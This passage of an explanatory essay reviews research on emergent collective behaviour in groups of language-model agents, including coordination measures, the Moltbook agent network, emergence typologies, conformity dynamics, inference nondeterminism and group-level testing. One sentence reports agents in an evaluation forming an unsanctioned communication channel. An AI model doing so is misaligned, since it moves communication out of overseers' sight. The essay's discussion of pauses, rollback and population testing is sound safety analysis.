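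The token market was also still changing when the runs ended. An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. At the final average of 160 tokens, an agent lost 60 units per round and would have gone bankrupt in the seventeenth. In the other market, agents broke even at 80% accuracy, and the final populations were well above that level.

### When is a group more than its members?

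A group of agents can look coordinated when its members are only reacting to the same information. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tries to measure the difference with a guessing game. Ten agents each name a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Identical agents can get stuck in this game. Suppose two agents have a target of 11 and both guess 5. The total is too low, so both guess 6. The total is then too high, so both go back to 5. They succeed only if one changes its guess and the other does not.

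One of Riedl's measures compares what the group's error V reveals about the next error with what the agents' separate guesses X₁, X₂ and so on reveal about it:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the error can take two equally likely values and stays the same from one round to the next. If the error depends on whether two agents' guesses differ, one guess alone may give no information about it, and S is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. If both agents always make the same guess, and that guess determines the error, S is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. A positive S means that the whole contains information about its future that its parts, taken separately, do not.

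Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. Agents in the first condition received only the rules. Those in the second also received a personality, and those in the third received a personality and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Measures of this kind were above zero on average in all three conditions. Only the instruction made the agents' joint behaviour a reliable predictor of the group's next error, but it did not significantly raise the success rate.

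The evidence comes from pooling many groups. In the main test of S, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, but the pooled result was highly significant. Riedl also notes that such estimates are difficult with short records, and that all the results come from one task.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses this study as a model for testing claims about emergence. According to the paper, the instruction to think about others moves the group into "a deep basin of attraction". The experiment does not establish this, because it compared separate groups with different prompts. Measuring the depth of a basin would require disturbing a group and seeing whether it recovered.

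### Agents on an open network

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topical forums. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards. Forums developed their own norms, which agents enforced even across forum boundaries. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers the site's first eight months, finds many of the statistical regularities of human online communities, along with some patterns that may be specific to AI agents.

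Similar statistics need not mean similar behaviour. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether the agents really interact or only produce text that looks like interaction. It concludes that Moltbook may be largely a thin imitation of human online behaviour, without sustained exchanges, unless agents socialise in a very different way. Models trained on forum discussions might produce text that looks like a forum even if they responded little to one another's posts.

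It is also uncertain who wrote the posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* states that no humans take part, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* acknowledges continuing debate about human presence and the verification of agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from emergent behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Even an agent that posts without help has an owner who chose its instructions, so if many agents suddenly took up a new topic, their owners might have caused it.

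*Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report from March 2026 that Meta had acquired the site. A new owner could change the rules or the membership, so a shift in behaviour around that time would not be good evidence of a transition produced by the agents' own interactions.

Agents have also organised themselves without anyone intending it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had formed an unsanctioned communication channel.

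### Observed and induced replacement

These studies differ in what one agent can pass to another and in how much of the change the researchers produced themselves.

| Study | What agents inherit or learn from | What succeeds | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | Their own last few games | Choices that match a partner's | Committed agents, added by the researchers, overturned conventions |
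| Vallinder and Hughes | Survivors' written strategies | Agents with the most resources | The program replaced half the agents each generation; cooperation collapsed by itself in some runs |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | A rewritten copy of a parent's prompt | Agents that stay solvent and profitable | Lineages displaced others under a fixed rule for removal and copying |
| Riedl | Feedback on the group's guesses; no inheritance | No selection between agents | Different prompts produced different coordination in separate groups |
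| Feng and colleagues | Other agents' posts | Posts that win approval | Norms formed without an experimenter |

There is good evidence that groups of language-model agents form lasting patterns, and that a committed minority can overturn some of them. There is much less evidence that established patterns break down without intervention, and it comes mainly from the collapses in a few Gemini runs of ten generations each. Stories may show something similar. Vallinder and Hughes cite work by Perez and colleagues in which language models rewrote stories as they passed them along a chain, and the stories changed in bursts.

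Most of the experiments are too short to show whether a stable convention would eventually collapse. Ashery and colleagues started ten Llama 3 populations in agreement on M and ran each for 100 rounds, and all ten stayed in agreement. But if the convention had a one in 1,000 chance of collapsing in each round, ten such runs would still have a 37% chance of showing no collapse. A Tangled Nature run can cover a million generations, whereas every round with language models costs money. In 2024, a single run of the donation game with Claude cost about ten dollars.

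Another limitation is that Ashery and colleagues and Vallinder and Hughes built each population from copies of one model, so all its members shared the same biases. In a mixed population, these biases might partly cancel out, or agents of one kind might act as a committed minority among the rest. Identical agents can also all change at once, which Young's theory leaves out. If the supplier replaces the model with a new version, every agent starts responding differently on the same day, and a convention could end without any build-up of chance deviations.

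## From simple-agent models to large AI systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations and small experiments. Applying it to AI systems that people rely on takes a further argument:

1. Large AI systems consist of many adapting parts that affect one another.
2. Systems of that kind can reorganise suddenly while their rules stay the same.
3. Therefore, knowing each part's rules, or testing each part alone, does not establish how the whole will behave.

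Premise 2 is only about what can happen, so the argument does not show how likely a particular system is to reorganise. It means that good results for the parts do not settle whether the system will reorganise.

Someone who knows every part's rules and all the connections could in principle simulate the whole system, but the simulation may take too long to predict what the system will do. Testing the parts one at a time doesn't provide enough information even to run the simulation, because the tests don't show how the parts affect one another.

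### Which systems fit the first premise?

A single language model that answers unrelated questions is not an evolving multi-agent system, because its weights, the numbers that determine its responses, stay fixed after training and one answer has no effect on the next. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes agents whose strategies are fixed from agents whose strategies change as they learn. Language-model agents with fixed weights can still adapt through what they remember, as in the naming game, or through prompts that successful agents pass on.

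The number of agents matters less than whether they affect one another. The twenty agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market never met, so that market does not fit the premise well. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare, although some already traded assets or recommended actions to military commanders. Moltbook, which opened about a year later, is a doubtful case because researchers disagree about how much its agents interact. The premise is true of some AI systems, but it has to be checked for each one.

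### Fromm's four types

In *Types and Forms of Emergence*, Fromm sorts emergence into four types by the feedback involved, and two recent safety studies have adopted his scheme.

| Type | Feedback | Fromm's examples | Predictability, according to Fromm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Simple | None from the whole to the parts | A clock; the pressure of a gas | Predictable |
| II. Weak | Either damping or amplifying | Foraging ants; short-lived fads | In principle, but not in every detail |
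| III. Multiple | Damping and amplifying together, often in many loops | Stock markets; ecosystems after a mass extinction | Often chaotic, or not predictable at all |
| IV. Strong | All of these, and between different systems | The origin of life; the origin of culture | Not even in principle |

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, consider types II and III relevant to AI agents. They set aside type I, whose parts are passive or follow fixed roles, and type IV, which they don't see in any current multi-agent system. They believe the type indicates what form of effect to expect, but not the effect itself.

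Fromm's scheme is a useful reminder to look for feedback loops but a poor basis for forecasts, and Fromm himself calls it a first step rather than a comprehensive theory. Rock-paper-scissors combines damping and amplifying loops, which would make it type III. Yet when wins outweigh losses, the shares of the three strategies settle at one third each from any start that includes all three. Fromm also puts the patterns of the Game of Life in type III, although he equates type II with Bedau's weak emergence, for which the Game of Life is the main example. Darius and colleagues put some systems with both kinds of feedback in the stable half of type II, where Fromm has only damping feedback.

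Darius and colleagues use the scheme to search for risks that could affect a large part of society. One is "Unpredictable Evolution", in which a system with many loops and a strong capacity to adapt develops harmful behaviour that nobody foresaw or can control. They support their list with published experiments and imagined scenarios, such as herding among trading agents in an electricity grid. The scenarios illustrate how harm might arise but are not evidence that it will.

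They also list the risk that a group of individually safe agents will behave unsafely. They cite experiments by Erisken and colleagues, in which a weighted sum of the results for single language models could not predict the behaviour of the group. This is a fairly weak test, because a better formula might have succeeded, but it does rule out the simplest way of predicting a group result from individual ones.

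### Agents that succeed alone and fail together

A simpler experiment supports the conclusion more directly. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, write F for a test that a behaviour either passes or fails, and call a result emergent when

F(whole) ≠ F(part 1) and F(part 2) and … and F(part N).

So a result is emergent if every part passes and the whole fails, or if the whole passes although some part fails.

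Two agents started in adjoining rooms, each with a target in the other's room. An agent lost 1 point per step and gained 50 for reaching a target. Each agent planned or learned its route without the other. Both were equally far from the only door, so they arrived together and blocked each other until the run ended after 30 steps. In another layout, two agents had to collect a row of coins. Both headed for the same coin, and the one that arrived second followed the other along the whole row without collecting anything.

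The researchers then changed the agents' costs or gave one of them an extra target, which sent it on a detour. Both agents now got through the door and reached their targets, in 13 steps on average for the learning agents and 16.8 for the planning agents. (Only six of the ten training runs for the learning agents had worked.)

Altmann and colleagues link these failures to Fromm's type III, but neither agent adapts while the two are together, and nothing reorganises. The two fixed agents get in each other's way at a single door. Individual tests can therefore miss a failure of the whole system even when there is no sudden reorganisation.

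### Evidence that adaptation is destabilising

Hammond and colleagues survey what can go wrong when agents keep adapting to one another. Their best-known case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated traders drove trading volume to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. More recent studies have concluded that these traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The crash is therefore evidence that feedback can amplify a disturbance, but not that a market will reorganise without one.

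Much of the other evidence comes from learning rules. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. A single agent will find the best policy under modest conditions, but several agents learning together can cycle without ever settling. Hammond and colleagues also cite games in which a small change in how much the agents explore abruptly changes the number of equilibria. Changing how much the agents explore is a change to the rules, so these games do not support premise 2.

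They acknowledge that most of this research covers small, abstract games with simple learning methods. They knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems when they wrote. One of the few examples with large models is a loop between GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3, whose results were stable or unstable depending on the initial input.

Their own experiment with news articles shows a gradual failure instead. GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 articles repeatedly, in a different style each time, and then answered factual questions about them. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining accuracy, so someone who had measured the loss from one rewrite could have roughly forecast the chain's accuracy, even though the chain did much worse than a single rewrite.

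### Were the models built to be unstable?

Tangled Nature and the Jain-Krishna model draw their relations at random, whereas the relations between AI agents follow from what the agents do. Researchers also built several models of sudden change to explain the fossil record, and they had little reason to publish a model that didn't produce such change.

Changing how newcomers join almost eliminated crashes in the Jain-Krishna model and removed the long quiet periods from simplified versions of Tangled Nature. This sensitivity is a serious objection to any estimate of how often AI systems will reorganise. We could not borrow a rate from one of these models without first knowing how newcomers join the AI system in question.

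The objection is weaker against the claim that sudden change can happen at all. Lindgren's strategies, whose relations came from a game, and Ray's programs, whose relations came from running code, also had long stable periods and quick takeovers.

### Design, foresight and supervision

People design AI agents for a purpose, and they can design the interaction too. Play settles in potential games, for example, and a small change in costs was enough to clear the blocked door. But a design that works for individual decisions does not guarantee good behaviour from agents that learn. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to it. Hammond and colleagues cite work showing that automated bidders in these auctions can fail to settle on their true values. A designer also usually controls only some of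 the agents. To imitate products from different suppliers, Altmann and colleagues trained their agents separately.

AI agents can also model one another, which molecules and bit strings can't do. This helps if it leads them to take different roles, but it can also reproduce the problem. In Riedl's guessing game, two identical agents that each expect the other to raise its guess may both hold back, so the total stays too low. Software agents could in theory read each other's code to establish trust, but Hammond and colleagues report that this has no practical applications yet.

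Probably the most important difference from Tangled Nature is that an AI system has an operator who can stop it, remove an agent or restore an earlier version. Hammond and colleagues propose enforced pauses and a return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a set threshold. They point to the temporary halt in trading during the flash crash, but they don't show that such measures would work for advanced AI agents.

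How much it helps to restore an earlier state should depend on why the system left it. If an unlikely run of chance events caused the change, another is unlikely to come soon, so the operator gains a lot of time. If a new agent caused it and is still connected, the same thing will probably happen again. Supervision also requires someone to notice a coming transition in time to act. In the Tangled Nature model, the alarm usually came only a few generations before a transition, and fast agents may leave people even less time.

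### Regular averages can still change abruptly

Another objection is that a population may behave regularly even if its members do not. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) provides some evidence for this. The probability that an agent holds an opinion follows a smooth curve as the majority for that opinion grows. The curve depends on two numbers, the pull of the majority and the agent's own bias. For two models and three pairs of opinions, it hardly changed when the models' answers were made more or less random.

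A smooth curve for each agent does not guarantee smooth change in the population, however. Let m be the share of agents that hold opinion A minus the share that hold B. A standard formula for a curve of this shape gives the probability that an agent chooses A as

½ [1 + tanh(βm + h)],

where β is the pull of the majority, h is the agent's own bias, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Take an invented case with β = 1.5 and h = 0.1. Where opinion is evenly split, an agent chooses A 55% of the time. But a population that starts with a large majority for B settles with only 10% of agents holding A, because the pull of the majority outweighs the bias.

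If the bias towards A grows slowly, A's share rises from 10% to about 18% by the time an agent facing an evenly split population would choose A 60% of the time. With slightly more bias, the majority for B can no longer sustain itself, and A's share jumps to about 96%. Tests of individual agents would have shown a mild and growing preference for A throughout. Someone who knew the whole curve could have calculated the jump, so regular behaviour makes forecasting easier if researchers measure how agents respond to one another.

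### Details and bounds

For safety, it is usually enough to know that a group of agents can't produce certain outcomes, or is very unlikely to. We can sometimes know this even when we can't predict every message the agents will exchange. For example, if each of 100 agents can spend at most $1,000, and a payment system outside their control enforces the limit, the group can't spend more than $100,000, however its members influence one another.

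Bounds that depend on how the agents behave are less reliable. In the classical models of opinion, each agent repeatedly moves to a weighted average of the opinions around it, sometimes including its own original opinion. If three agents start with estimates of 40%, 50% and 70%, no later estimate can fall below 40% or rise above 70%. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups from some families of language models move outside their initial range. For these groups, assuming that discussion can only bring views closer together would give the wrong range of possible outcomes as well as the wrong details.

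The simple models therefore support only a limited warning. A system's behavior may still have limits when its details are unpredictable, but any claim about those limits needs a reason that still applies when the agents interact.

### The same request, different answers

Language models add a further source of divergence. A model writes one token at a time, normally choosing each at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so the same request should get the same answer every time. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial services still give varying answers at this setting.

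The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues attribute the varying answers to rounding, the arbitrary order in which parallel processors finish their work, and the amplification of tiny differences inside the network.

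According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), rounding and parallel processing alone do not fully explain the behavior. Drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, the paper explains that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. Repeating the calculation for the same batch can give exactly the same result, but a different batch size may change the order in which the server adds the numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

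Once two runs of a language model differ by one token, each continues from a different text. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a blog post, reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, all with the same first 102 tokens. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), two runs of a programming agent at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens, then diverged and ended with opposite outcomes.

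The effect of temperature varies with the task. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) found nearly deterministic behaviour at temperature zero when two agents played a game, but *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that conversations among several agents still differed between runs at temperature zero. Random token choice may also matter less than group structure. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), group structure accounted for 42% of the variation in how diverse the agents' ideas were, and temperature for about 14%.

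A different token may be a small disturbance that soon dies away in a population near a stable state, but near the border between two basins it could determine which convention the population adopts. This variation in tokens also makes experiments harder to repeat. A researcher can replay a Tangled Nature run exactly from the starting value of its random number generator, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) warns that fixing this value may not be enough to make a language model's output repeatable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that engineers can remove many of the causes, but that doing so has drawbacks.

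### Testing whole populations

If tests of individual agents can miss failures of the group, developers should also test the group. There is some evidence that group tests find failures that individual tests miss. Running two agents together revealed the blocked door and the useless chase, and fixing these problems improved performance across 20 random coin arrangements. The naming game revealed collective biases that did not appear in agents' first choices. These results can't show how many failures group tests would miss in a deployed system.

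The length of a test matters as well as the number of runs. If a population had a constant one in 100,000 chance of collapse per round, 300,000 rounds would include at least one collapse about 95% of the time. Testers could split those rounds among many short runs, but only if the risk stays constant. In Ray's longest runs of Tierra, small programs dominated for at least 178 million instructions before much longer ones replaced them, so a thousand fresh runs of 100 million instructions each might never have shown the change.

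Repeating a run from the same start shows how much the outcome depends on chance. In the naming game, for example, Llama 3.1 populations chose the same letter in all 40 runs, while Claude populations varied. A single run would not have shown this difference. Even 40 identical results leave some doubt, because an outcome with a 7% chance in each run would be absent from all 40 about one time in 18.

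Removing one agent at a time can reveal which ones the others depend on. Counting each agent's connections is not enough, as the keystones in the Jain-Krishna model showed. Since language-model runs can differ even when no agent is removed, a tester would have to compare many runs with the agent and many without it. The test can also miss a dependence if two agents can each do the same job, because removing either one changes nothing. Removing agents in pairs could reveal this, but 100 agents form 4,950 pairs. The results may also become outdated, since a type can become a keystone or stop being one when other types come or go.

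For the same reason, a population needs retesting when a new model joins, even if the model has passed its own tests. Tests of the existing agents can't reveal a newcomer's effect on them, as with the Tangled Nature mutant, and groups that are stable separately may not coexist, as in AlChemy. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents with a wide variety of partners and introducing new models gradually.

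Large tests are expensive, so Hammond and colleagues suggest that smaller language models, trained to imitate larger ones in a limited setting, could sometimes replace them. Testers would need to check that the smaller models also respond to one another as the larger ones do. In the naming game, the number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention differed widely between models, so a threshold measured with one model could be badly wrong for another.
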